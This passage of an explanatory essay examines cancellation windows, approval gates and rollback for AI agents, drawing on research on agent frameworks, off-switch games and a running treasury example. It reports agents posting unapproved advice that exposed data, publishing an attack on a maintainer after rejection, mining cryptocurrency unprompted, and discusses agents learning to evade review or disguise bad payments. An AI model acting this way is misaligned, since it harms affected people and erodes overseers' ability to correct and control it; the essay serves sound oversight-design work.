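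Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see where different rules would have paused the agent. A simple rule required approval before any action that wrote data. Their own gate also recorded whether the agent had read any data during the session. If it had, the gate classified any later call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

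Attacks succeeded in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these attacks to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29, while the simple rule would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have produced only nine more approval requests than the simple rule (1,904 versus 1,895), and both would have averaged about 1.6 per run.

All 11 additional attacks involved fetching a web page, which looks like reading but can carry data out in the request. When the researchers treated fetches as ordinary reads, their gate also caught only 18. The result is therefore good evidence for guarding web requests after an agent has read private data, but it provides little evidence about the five classes. A replay also can't establish whether a person would have refused the action, or what the agent would have tried next.

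*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility more aggressively. Its program blocks a call unless it can find a sequence of actions that would undo the call well enough. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, this raised the average score of four of six models by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. But across airline, retail and telecom tasks, scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. The retail score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the blocks prevented.

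*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reversibility to choose the kind of check. Its controller can run an action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person. In a simulation of 20-action tasks, the controller left a harmful error in 7.02% of tasks, compared with 14.75% for a gate that considered only how likely each action was to fail. When the controller could only verify actions, whatever their reversibility, the figure rose to 15.53%. A simpler gate that multiplied the probability of failure by the damage did slightly better than the full controller, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to people.

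Those percentages depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how well the checks work. In their simulation, human approval removes 96% of failures. Anthropic's paid testers caught a far smaller share of dangerous commands, so human reviewers at a company that copied the controller might prevent a much smaller share of failures.

### When nobody answers

The system in *Right to History* rejects a held action when its time limit expires, but the action can wait indefinitely if the operator hasn't set a limit.

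Some designs can postpone the decision on an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an action can wait for a condition, such as a security check on the service it will use. If the condition isn't met by a deadline, the system evaluates the action again and often pauses it or passes it to a person. The treasury could similarly alert the finance director at 07:30 if nobody had opened the 02:00 announcement. The company would then have a second chance to catch a bad payment, but only if the director could still cancel it by 08:00.

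Fewer designs execute a held action automatically when the hold expires. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the proposal for agent identities, does this for trades. *RASSG* (2026) also lets a running tool call continue unless it is cancelled, but a program rather than a person decides whether to cancel it. Gmail's familiar "undo send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, then sends it unless the user cancels.

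These rules give the word "timeout" opposite meanings. A company that moves its agent from one product to another could turn a safe default into a dangerous one without changing any number in its settings. Before giving the agent access to real money, the company should let a harmless test action time out and see whether it runs.

Delayed execution with a human veto seems rare for agents. Approval prompts are common, and some companies sell tools for undoing an agent's work, such as Rubrik's Agent Rewind, launched in 2025, which reverses selected changes. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, found no general layer that holds an agent's actions across email, calendars, files and other services. Companies may have built private versions without describing them publicly. Agents are also subject to delays that existing services impose on everyone, such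 as Amazon's waiting period before it deletes an encryption key.

miclchen proposes building the missing layer with three tiers. Reading a file would happen immediately, and deleting data permanently would need explicit approval. In the middle tier, the layer would turn emails into drafts and meetings into tentative events until somebody reviewed them as a batch. Silence leaves the batch waiting, so this is an approval rule rather than a veto.

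In miclchen's example, a recruiting agent leaves 17 actions in the queue after an hour's work: eight email replies, three interviews, five changes to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. miclchen guesses that a person could review them in three to five minutes. That allows less than 20 seconds per action, which is enough to notice an email to the wrong person but probably not a confidential detail in an email's third paragraph.

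The agent may also mistake a queued action for a completed one. After queuing an email, it may write a follow-up that could reach the recipient first. The treasury agent might tell a supplier that the money is on its way while the payment is still pending. The executor should therefore report "pending until 08:00" instead of "done", and hold any message that depends on the payment until the payment has gone out.

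### Payments that leave after someone rejects them

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether stopping an agent prevents its actions. The tests covered six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Small programs recorded exactly when an action took effect, without involving a language model. Each framework failed at least one test.

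The table describes the failures as a treasurer might experience them if the action were a payment.

| What the treasurer sees | What happened | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| "Waiting for approval", then "rejected" | A payment on a parallel branch went out during the wait | All five frameworks that ask before acting |
| One approval but two payments | The framework restarted a step after the approval and repeated a payment it had already made | Both versions of LangGraph |
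| "Cancelled" | A payment already in progress went out afterwards | All six, though in Python only when the payment ran on a separate thread |
| "Timed out" | The payment went out anyway | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it requests a person's feedback only after a tool has run. The timeout failure is particularly confusing because a treasurer who sees "timed out" may pay the supplier by hand, and the original payment may then arrive as well.

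The false rejection happens because a framework can run several branches of a job at once, and an approval prompt pauses only its own branch while others in the same step continue. Suppose the treasury agent proposes a $400,000 payment and an email telling the supplier that the money is coming. If only the payment needs approval, the framework may send the email while the treasurer is still deciding. If the treasurer then rejects the payment, the supplier will already have been promised the money in writing.

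Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the prompt in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the prompt on its own branch. Responding faster wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework lets anyone reject it.

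When real language models chose the actions, a consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). The rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Khan got the 18% from three tasks that tend to make models propose several actions together, using a test program that put the consequential action beside the approval prompt instead of after it. The figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use. Developers can avoid this failure by putting the payment after the prompt, as the 363 actions on the prompt's own branch show.

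In more natural tasks, the danger seems to depend heavily on the job. On customer-service tasks that other researchers had written, two models proposed 71 batches containing a consequential action, none of which also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it jobs that needed two such actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

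Khan didn't measure how often cancellations and timeouts fail in use. A search of public bug reports found 13 relevant incidents: six repeated actions, two failed cancellations, and five cases of several approval requests at once. None of those five reports described an action that took effect while the user was deciding. Users may not notice such a failure, or may blame the tool, so the reports can't show how common it is.

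### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix is a separate program called SoundGate, which every tool must call before it acts. The gate refuses an action if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released the same action. Otherwise, it holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. A late request from a cancelled run may still reach the gate, but the gate will refuse it.

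With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. Connecting a Python framework required a 22-line wrapper and no changes to the framework. In 20 customer-service sessions, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each. Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so these results show that the gate works as intended in small systems. A large company would also have to find every tool that needs the wrapper.

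Even one tool that someone forgot to route through the gate can bypass it. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the tools' network access, except to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody can investigate, instead of silently sending a payment. If the gate is down, the tools do not act.

The gate detects a repeated action only within the same run, so two runs could each pay the same invoice. The executor still needs to check whether somebody has already paid the invoice. The gate also can't recall a payment it has released, even if the bank hasn't yet replied.

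SoundGate uses an approval rule and will hold an action forever if nobody decides. Khan added a timer that rejects the action after a set limit, and showed that a later approval couldn't reverse the rejection. A company could turn this into a veto rule by having the timer approve the action at the end of the cancellation window, unless somebody had already rejected it. If the timer crashed, a payment would stay on hold, which is better than sending it early. But the timer would need a credential that can approve payments. The gate should accept that credential only for payments whose window has ended, or a thief who controlled the timer could skip the wait.

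### An invoice withdrawn at 05:30

A delay gives people time to catch a mistake, but the facts behind an action can change before it runs. There is little experimental evidence on how well agents' executors handle such changes. Khan leaves the freshness of data out of scope, and CASEL defines a check for outdated evidence but doesn't test it.

Suppose the treasury agent announces the $400,000 payment with these preconditions:

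- the invoice is still open and still for $400,000,
- nobody has paid it by another route,
- the supplier's bank details haven't changed,
- the account has at least $400,000 available,
- the agent still has permission to make the payment.

The cancellation window ends at 08:00, and the payment expires at noon. The invoice turns out to be genuine, but the supplier has billed for a part it never delivered.

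1. At 02:00, the agent announces the payment. All five preconditions hold.
2. At 05:30, the supplier withdraws the invoice and issues a new one for $360,000. The company's accounting system records both changes.
3. At 07:00, the treasurer reads the announcement, compares it with a copy of the original invoice and sees nothing wrong.
4. At 08:00, the executor finds that the invoice is no longer open. It discards the payment and tells the treasurer and the agent why.
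5. At 08:01, the agent proposes a payment of $360,000 against the new invoice, which starts a new six-hour window.

The executor must not change the amount and pay $360,000 at 08:00. Nobody has seen that payment or had a chance to cancel it, and the new invoice might be the forged one. The supplier has to wait until 14:01, unless the treasurer approves the new payment sooner.

An expiry time prevents overdue actions from running after an outage. Suppose the executor crashes at 07:50 and restarts the next morning. Without an expiry time, it might send every payment that fell due while it was down, long after the treasurer assumed they had failed. If the payments expired at noon on the day of the crash, the executor discards them and the agent has to propose them again. OpenZeppelin's grace period does the same for changes to smart contracts.

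The recheck depends on the company's records. If the supplier withdraws the invoice in an email that nobody has processed, the accounting system still shows it as open and the payment goes out. The agent may be the first to read that email, so it should be able to withdraw pending actions, but only its own. A forged email could then make the agent withdraw a genuine payment, but this would only delay the payment.

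Preconditions also shouldn't be stricter than necessary. If the payment required the account to hold exactly its 02:00 balance, almost any other transaction would block it. Requiring at least $400,000 is enough. For a currency purchase, the agent could announce a maximum price, and the executor would discard the purchase if the price rose above it.

Longer windows lead to more outdated payments. Suppose the agent announces 480 payments a day, each waits 15.6 hours, and one invoice in 200 changes on any given day. The expected number of payments that become outdated while waiting is

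$$480\times\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{15.6}{24}\approx 1.6\text{ per day}.$$

Without a recheck, the company would make about 11 payments a week that were right when the agent proposed them but had since become wrong. Some of the benefit of a long window would come from correcting mistakes that the window had caused.

The executor should run this check as late as it can while still leaving time for a cancellation to work. *RASSG* applies this rule to tool calls that are already running and whose arguments may still change. Its controller lets a call continue until the last regular check at which the tool could acknowledge a cancellation in time. It then compares the expected loss from finishing the call with outdated arguments to the loss from cancelling it and discarding useful work. If the treasury's bank needs ten minutes to stop an instruction, the executor must run its last check more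 than ten minutes before the money moves.

### Undoing an action afterwards

When an action is easy to reverse, a company can let the agent act immediately and fix mistakes later. If rollback can't restore the earlier state exactly, the company can compensate for the mistake with another action, such as cancelling a flight and paying a fee.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies how much an agent should undo when the user changes the instructions during a job. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed. It keeps the work before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after it as far as possible, and makes a new plan.

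In tests with simulated tools, this did about as well as restarting, scoring 3.07 out of 5 compared with 3.17. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, while restarting discarded 11.41, or 14.6 times as many. A language model gave the scores, and every change of instructions contradicted an action the agent had already taken, so the savings might differ in real jobs. But the result suggests that a person can cancel one action without discarding the agent's other good work.

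Rollback becomes riskier once somebody else has used the result. Waghmare and Sufi had a test program edit a file and another writer then change a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all four versions of the test. Merging the two histories kept that change, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

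A rollback can also look successful when it isn't. In one database test, the agent's tool created a table and another user added a row to it. Rolling back by deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other user's row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have passed. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, the usual undo removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's change in place.

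An undo therefore needs preconditions too. The program should check whether anybody has changed the file or table since the agent did, and stop if they have. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, such checks preserved the later work, but somebody then had to decide what to do about the agent's mistake.

The same undo may also work on one computer and fail on another. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Before letting its agent take an action freely because it is "reversible", a company should try reversing that action on its own systems.

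Compensating for an action involves some loss even when it works. A common method, called the saga pattern, pairs each step of a job with an action that makes up for it, and runs those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. Zhai and colleagues point out that once the agent has acted, better planning can't remove the loss, and the company can reduce it only by changing the tools or delaying the steps that cause it. miclchen gives the example of withdrawing a job offer, which is formally possible but can badly damage trust. Some effects, such as revealing a secret, have no remedy.

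A delay holds an action at a stage when it is still easy to stop. It also slows every good action, whereas rollback takes effort mainly when there is a mistake. The treasury agent could rename files immediately if the system keeps the old names, and could book refundable travel within a budget. The $400,000 payment should wait, because getting the money back would depend on somebody else.

Sometimes the company can split an action so that only the irreversible part waits, as Amazon does by disabling an encryption key before deleting it. When the agent deletes a document, the executor can move it to a trash folder and erase it 30 days later unless somebody restores it. The agent could defeat this protection by emptying the trash, so its action menu shouldn't include that command.

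## Where the comparison with signed transactions fails

The case for delaying an agent's actions borrows its logic from Bitcoin vaults. An owner who can stop any withdrawal can keep a thief from taking the coins, so a company that can stop any of its agent's actions should be able to prevent the harm they would do. That inference needs four premises:

1. Every consequential effect passes through the gate, the point where the executor holds and releases actions.
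2. The fixed message determines what will happen.
3. No harm occurs before execution.
4. The actor doesn't adapt to the possibility of cancellation.

If the first three premises hold, every harm comes from a pending action that somebody could have cancelled, though reviewers may still miss it. The fourth premise is about whether past results predict future ones. Suppose the treasurer caught 40 of 50 fake payments last year. That rate applies next year only if whoever causes the fake payments hasn't changed them in response.

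Bitcoin meets the first three premises for the movement of coins. Coins move only through a transaction that the network accepts, and in a deleted-key vault nobody can sign a new one. The transaction specifies every amount and every receiving script, so all the computers on the network compute the same result. The coins stay where they are until a block includes the transaction. Swambo and colleagues say the security of a deleted-key covenant depends on four assumptions: the network's computers keep agreeing on its record, nobody can work out a private key from a public one, the keys came from random numbers, and the owner deleted them.

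In ordinary finance, a covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as keeping enough insurance. A Bitcoin covenant can enforce conditions only on coins, so it can't settle a dispute over an unpaid debt. Similarly, a vault controls where the treasury's 10 BTC go but not whether the supplier delivers the parts.

Thieves adapt, for example by waiting for a genuine withdrawal, but a thief facing a working vault can choose only which of a few transactions to broadcast and when. Swambo and colleagues could therefore describe the catastrophic cases one by one, which nobody could do for an agent that also sends emails.

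### Effects that never reach the gate

An agent can do harm through what it tells people. At Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The Information reports that the agent then posted its own answer without approval. An employee followed the flawed advice, which gave engineers access to company and user data they had no permission to see. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the exposure lasted more than two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

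An executor could have held the agent's own forum post, but not the change that exposed the data, because an employee made that change.

The treasury has the same weakness. Suppose the agent tells the treasurer on a Friday evening that the company's bank is failing. The treasurer believes it, opens the emergency route and moves $6 million by hand. The agent has caused the transfer without having access to the emergency route.

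An agent can also use a resource that nobody thought to guard. Marino and Juels mention researchers at Alibaba who discovered that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A gate on outgoing payments would not have stopped it, because mining uses computing power and brings money in.

The best reply is for the company to claim only that no money leaves a particular account without a cancellation window, rather than that people can stop anything harmful the agent does. It can check this narrower claim by listing every person and program able to move the money. It can also put the gate on the account instead of the agent, so that payments made by people wait too. At Meta, a delay on every change that widened access to user data would have applied to the employee as well as the agent.

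That delay would also slow down people who know what they are doing. If 40 engineers each make one such change a week and wait four hours for it, their changes spend a combined 160 hours a week in the queue.

The narrower claim also does not cover advice. The agent could still persuade somebody to hire the wrong person or approve an unsafe design. The company would need other protections, such as a rule that staff confirm important facts without the agent. Delaying the advice is rarely practical, because someone who asks 30 questions a day and waits ten minutes for each answer would spend five hours waiting.

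### Messages that don't settle what will happen

A payment instruction is unusually complete, because once the treasurer knows the account, payee, amount, currency and date, the agent has nothing left to decide. With 200 approved suppliers and a $10,000 cap, about 200 million payments are possible, counting every cent, but a few simple rules can classify them all.

"Send an email" is also a single entry on an action menu, but it covers every message that anyone could write. The executor can freeze the email, and a hash will detect a changed comma as reliably as a changed payee. But the treasurer can read the exact words and still not know what effect they will have. An email that says "we accept your revised terms" may commit the company to a contract that only a lawyer could assess.

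Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, experienced this problem in February 2026. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reports that an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a minor speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports Shambaugh's account that the agent had used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, driven by ego and fear of competition.

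"Comment on a change request" and "publish a blog post" would look harmless in a programming agent's list of possible actions. A cancellation window would have helped only if somebody had read the post in time and cared enough to cancel it. The agent's owner would presumably have held the right to cancel, but the post harmed Shambaugh, who would have learned of it only when it appeared.

Even careful reading may not reveal a problem in code. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a chief executive with no technical background who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes a change to the login system. It has discovered a hidden flaw in a related part of the software. The change will expose that flaw, causing some logins to fail when many people use the system at once. Even if the announcement included every line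 of the new code, the chief executive would see nothing wrong. An expert might miss the problem too, because the flaw is in code that the agent isn't changing.

A company can make the second premise true again by replacing free text with structured fields. For a payment reminder, the agent could supply a customer number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date, and the executor would write the email from a fixed template. For software, the agent might be allowed to set the number of servers from 4 to 20 but not to release new code. A reviewer could judge these actions almost as easily as a payment.

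But if the company sent only templates, it would lose much of its reason for using a language model. It couldn't use a template to answer a customer who asks why this month's bill is higher than last month's. It could use templates for routine messages and require approval for the rest, but someone would have to read each of the other messages before it was sent.

For code, the company can also release a change to 1% of users first, which limits the damage without anyone having to predict it. But the flaw in Tong's example appears only when many people log in at once, so a small trial might not reveal it.

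### When the payee is a program

An attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending about $100,000 worth of ether. The amount and the address were enough to describe the whole loss, so anyone who had seen the pending payment and recognised the address as a stranger's could have cancelled it.

If the payee is a smart contract, the amount and address still show which coins will move, but the contract's code determines what happens to them next. Marino and Juels describe an agent that funds a contract offering a bounty for a crime. The contract automatically pays whoever meets its conditions, and people may take up the offer long after someone shuts the agent down. In another example, an agent creates a pyramid scheme that keeps drawing in victims after the agent stops operating.

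The cancellation window is then the last chance to prevent everything the contract will do, because even its creator usually can't change or delete it afterwards. A reviewer needs to understand the contract's code to judge the payment, which makes the payment as hard to assess as a software release.

The executor could pay only contracts on an approved list, but this would shut the agent out of many blockchain services. Marino and Juels suggest that researchers look into kill switches for contracts that agents create. A kill switch would let somebody stop the process after it had started. But people use these contracts partly because neither side can back out, so a switch would make honest contracts less attractive. A thief could also steal the switch.

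### Harm during the window

Announcing an action can do harm even if somebody later cancels it.

Text can do harm as soon as somebody reads it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, November 2026) described employees' concerns about actions that Meta's agent had taken without being asked. They feared it could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If one customer reads another customer's message in their chat, deleting it a minute later doesn't undo the disclosure.

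The executor can hold outgoing text before anyone outside the company sees it. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a letter but would ruin a live chat. Software could check chat messages much faster, though it would catch only the leaks it could recognise.

Holding the text of a pending action also means showing it to reviewers. A pending payroll can reveal every salary to anyone with the right to cancel it, so giving more people that right exposes the salaries to more people. The system could show reviewers only the total and any changes since last month, but a single wrong salary would then be harder to spot.

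The executor reserves money for pending payments, so an agent that announces $10 million in payments ties up the entire treasury. That night's payroll fails, even if the treasurer cancels all the agent's payments the next morning. A cap on the total value of pending payments would prevent this but could also delay genuine payments on a busy day.

Delaying a trade creates a different problem, because other traders can act on it first. Suppose the treasury plans to sell 1 million units of a thinly traded token at $2 each, and the pending sale appears in a public queue. Other traders sell first, and the price falls by 3% before the window closes. The treasury receives $60,000 less. It could cancel the sale, but it would still hold the tokens, and the price might not recover.

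Announcing a security fix two days before it takes effect can be even more dangerous, because the new code may show thieves where the weakness is while they can still exploit it.

One reply is that the company can hide pending actions from outsiders by publishing only a hash and privately sending the details to the people who can cancel. The hashed data should include a long random number, or an outsider could guess the contents. If there were only 200 million possible payments to approved suppliers, an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match.

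Hiding an action also hides it from outsiders who might have noticed a mistake. This matters little when a company pays its own bills, since strangers can't check its invoices anyway, but it matters much more for a service such as Compound, whose users need to see a bad change coming so they can withdraw their money. The people who receive the private details could also trade on them.

### Whether an agent would choose to wait

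Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action with value $U$ to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about $U$. It can:

- act at once, which yields $U$,
- announce the action and wait for the human either to allow it, which yields $U$, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0,
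- switch itself off, which yields 0.

The second choice closely resembles a cancellation window, except that the human in the game always answers. If the human always decides correctly and waiting is free, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ge 0.$$

The gain is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision then gives the robot useful information, because the human stops only harmful actions.

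Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 20=7.$$

A perfect reviewer would stop only the bad actions, raising the expected value to 9. For an imperfect reviewer, let $d$ be the share of bad actions the reviewer cancels, $f$ the share of good actions the reviewer cancels, and $c$ the cost of the delay. The expected value after a window is

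$$0.9\times 10(1-f)-0.1\times 20(1-d)-c=7+2d-9f-c.$$

The agent prefers the window when $2d>9f+c$.

| Reviewer | Bad actions cancelled | Good actions cancelled | Cost of delay | Value after the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0 | 9.00 |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 0.2 | 7.95 |
| Nervous | 90% | 25% | 0.2 | 6.35 |
| Inattentive | 13.6% | 3% | 0.2 | 6.80 |
| Asleep | 0% | 0% | 0.2 | 6.80 |

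The inattentive reviewer catches bad actions at the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers and rejects good ones at the rate ordinary Claude Code users rejected commands overall. These two rates come from different groups, and the other figures are invented. On these numbers, the inattentive reviewer is worth no more to the agent than a sleeping one, because the harm prevented almost equals the value of the good work lost.

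The nervous reviewer catches more bad actions than the careful one but leaves the agent worse off than if it had acted at once. Good actions are nine times as common as bad ones here, so needless cancellations add up quickly. A reviewer who cancelled actions at random would always make things worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a formula for the chance that the human allows an action:

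$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The human makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, and more mistakes overall when $\beta$ is larger. In this example, if delay does no harm, the agent prefers to wait when $\beta$ is below about 7.5. At that value, the human cancels 94% of bad actions but also 21% of good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate extremely poor judgement with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

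A more confident agent has less reason to wait. If it puts the chance of harm at 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7, and even a perfect reviewer adds only 0.2. Developers could make the agent more doubtful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubt makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot and the human want the same thing. Suppose the treasury agent's training has left it valuing only completed payments, so that a fraudulent payment also counts as +10. Acting at once is then worth 10, and waiting is worth

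$$10-d-9f-c.$$

This agent loses from every cancellation, so a better reviewer gives it more reason to avoid the window.

An enforced delay doesn't depend on the agent's preference. If the executor holds the only bank login, the agent can't pay at once and can only announce the payment or do nothing. Even with the nervous reviewer, the agent still has a reason to announce it, because on the agent's original estimates announcing is worth 6.35 and doing nothing is worth 0.

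Enforcement also protects the company if the agent's estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent thinks a tenth of the payments are bad, but half of them are. On average, paying at once is then worth −5, while a window with the careful reviewer is worth +2.55.

The agent's preference still matters if there is a way around the gate. An agent has no reason to look for one if it benefits from waiting, but it might if it expects to lose by waiting. When the reviewer is asleep, an action is worth 6.80 under a veto rule but nothing under an approval rule, because it never happens. A veto rule therefore gives an agent that expects to lose by waiting less reason to avoid oversight, but it also lets bad actions through while the reviewer is asleep.

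### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent has code that works properly on only one of them. The person knows which version the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

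| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3, the code works | −5, the computer crashes |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1, the code fails safely | +5, the code works faster |

If the agent always waits, a person with version 1.0 should stop it, because running the unknown code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should let it run the code, because doing so is worth +2. The overall average is 1.

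They do better if the agent runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code. The person can then infer from the wait that the agent has the newer code, and will allow it to run only on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. The best policy skips review half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goal.

Enforcing a delay would bring the average back down to 1 if the announcement said only "delete files". If it also said which version the code was for, the person could allow both working combinations and stop the other two, which would raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without any loss.

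Partial improvements in communication or in the human's information can make an agent wait less often. Garber and colleagues show that adding one possible message to a limited set can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. In an example with three operating systems, the agent always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but skips review for one of its two types of code if the human knows the full number.

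These results assume a single decision, free human feedback, shared goals and a rational human. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether such cases are common in practice. But the example is a good reason to include the agent's evidence in the announcement.

Tong's model adds a cost for asking. In the main example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see. A fast retrieval from the shelf is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a problem at 30%, so she values the retrieval at

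$$0.7\times 430-0.3\times 840=49.$$

She would allow the retrieval even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask and goes ahead with a retrieval it knows to be dangerous.

If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it detects a danger, the question would be a warning, and she would stop the retrieval. A compulsory cancellation window removes that signal because every retrieval goes through it, safe or dangerous. If every announcement looks the same, she lets all the retrievals proceed.

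The announcement therefore needs a separate place for the agent to state its concerns. If its warnings were accurate, the operator would stop only the dangerous retrievals, and the average value would rise from 49 to 301, before subtracting any loss from announcing the retrievals. The executor can enforce the delay, but it can't force the agent to warn honestly.

### Learning from cancellations

Whether an agent adapts to cancellations depends partly on its training. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines how reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards by trial and error, respond when the environment or a supervisor sometimes changes their chosen actions.

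A method called Q-learning estimates the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula assumes that the agent will get to take its best next action, $a'$, even if a supervisor would stop it. After enough learning, the agent behaves as though nobody ever changed its actions.

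One version of Sarsa, another learning method, uses the next action that actually takes place. Interventions that reduce the reward therefore lower the value of situations where they are likely, so the agent has a reason to avoid those situations. Methods that search directly for the behaviour that earns the most reward can adapt to interventions too. However, an agent trained to ignore interventions also won't learn to avoid damage to itself.

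Langlois and Everitt studied simple environments and what each method eventually learns. Their results show that developers can influence whether an agent adapts, but not how a large language model with a bank account will behave. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent likewise learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. It defers because of those rewards rather than because it is unsure what the human wants.

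A company would welcome some kinds of adaptation. If the treasurer keeps cancelling payments that have no purchase order, the agent should learn to include one. But an agent, like a forger, can also learn from cancellations how to make bad payments look better, so a fall in cancellations may not mean that the payments have improved.

The company can tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of completed payments against outside evidence. Suppose cancellations fall from 5% to 1% of proposed payments, while the share of completed payments that are bad rises from 2% to 6%. If every cancelled payment was bad, the agent is proposing about the same share of bad payments as before, and the treasurer is catching fewer of them. The company should keep the results of these checks out of the agent's training, or the agent may adapt to the checks as well.

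### Six resources compared

The table assumes that the agent can reach each resource only through the executor. No resource guarantees the fourth premise, so the last column shows what an adaptive actor could still change.

| Resource | Every effect passes through the gate | The fixed message determines what happens | No harm before execution | What an adapting actor can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
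| Coins in a vault | Yes | Yes, for where the coins go | Yes, for the coins | Which signed transaction to broadcast, and when |
| Bank payments | Only if people's payments also wait | Yes, for the payee and amount | Mostly, though reviewers see private details | Payees and amounts within the menu |
| Database deletion | Only if other users' deletions also wait | Yes for the records, no for the services that need them | Yes, if the data stays available during the window | Which records to delete, and when |
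| Code release | Only if there is no other way to release code | No | Mostly, though a pending repair can reveal a weakness | Anything in the code |
| Email | Only for the sending, since readers act on their own | No | Yes, if nobody outside sees the draft | The recipients and the wording |
| Advice | No | No | No, because the reader already has it | Anything the agent tells people |
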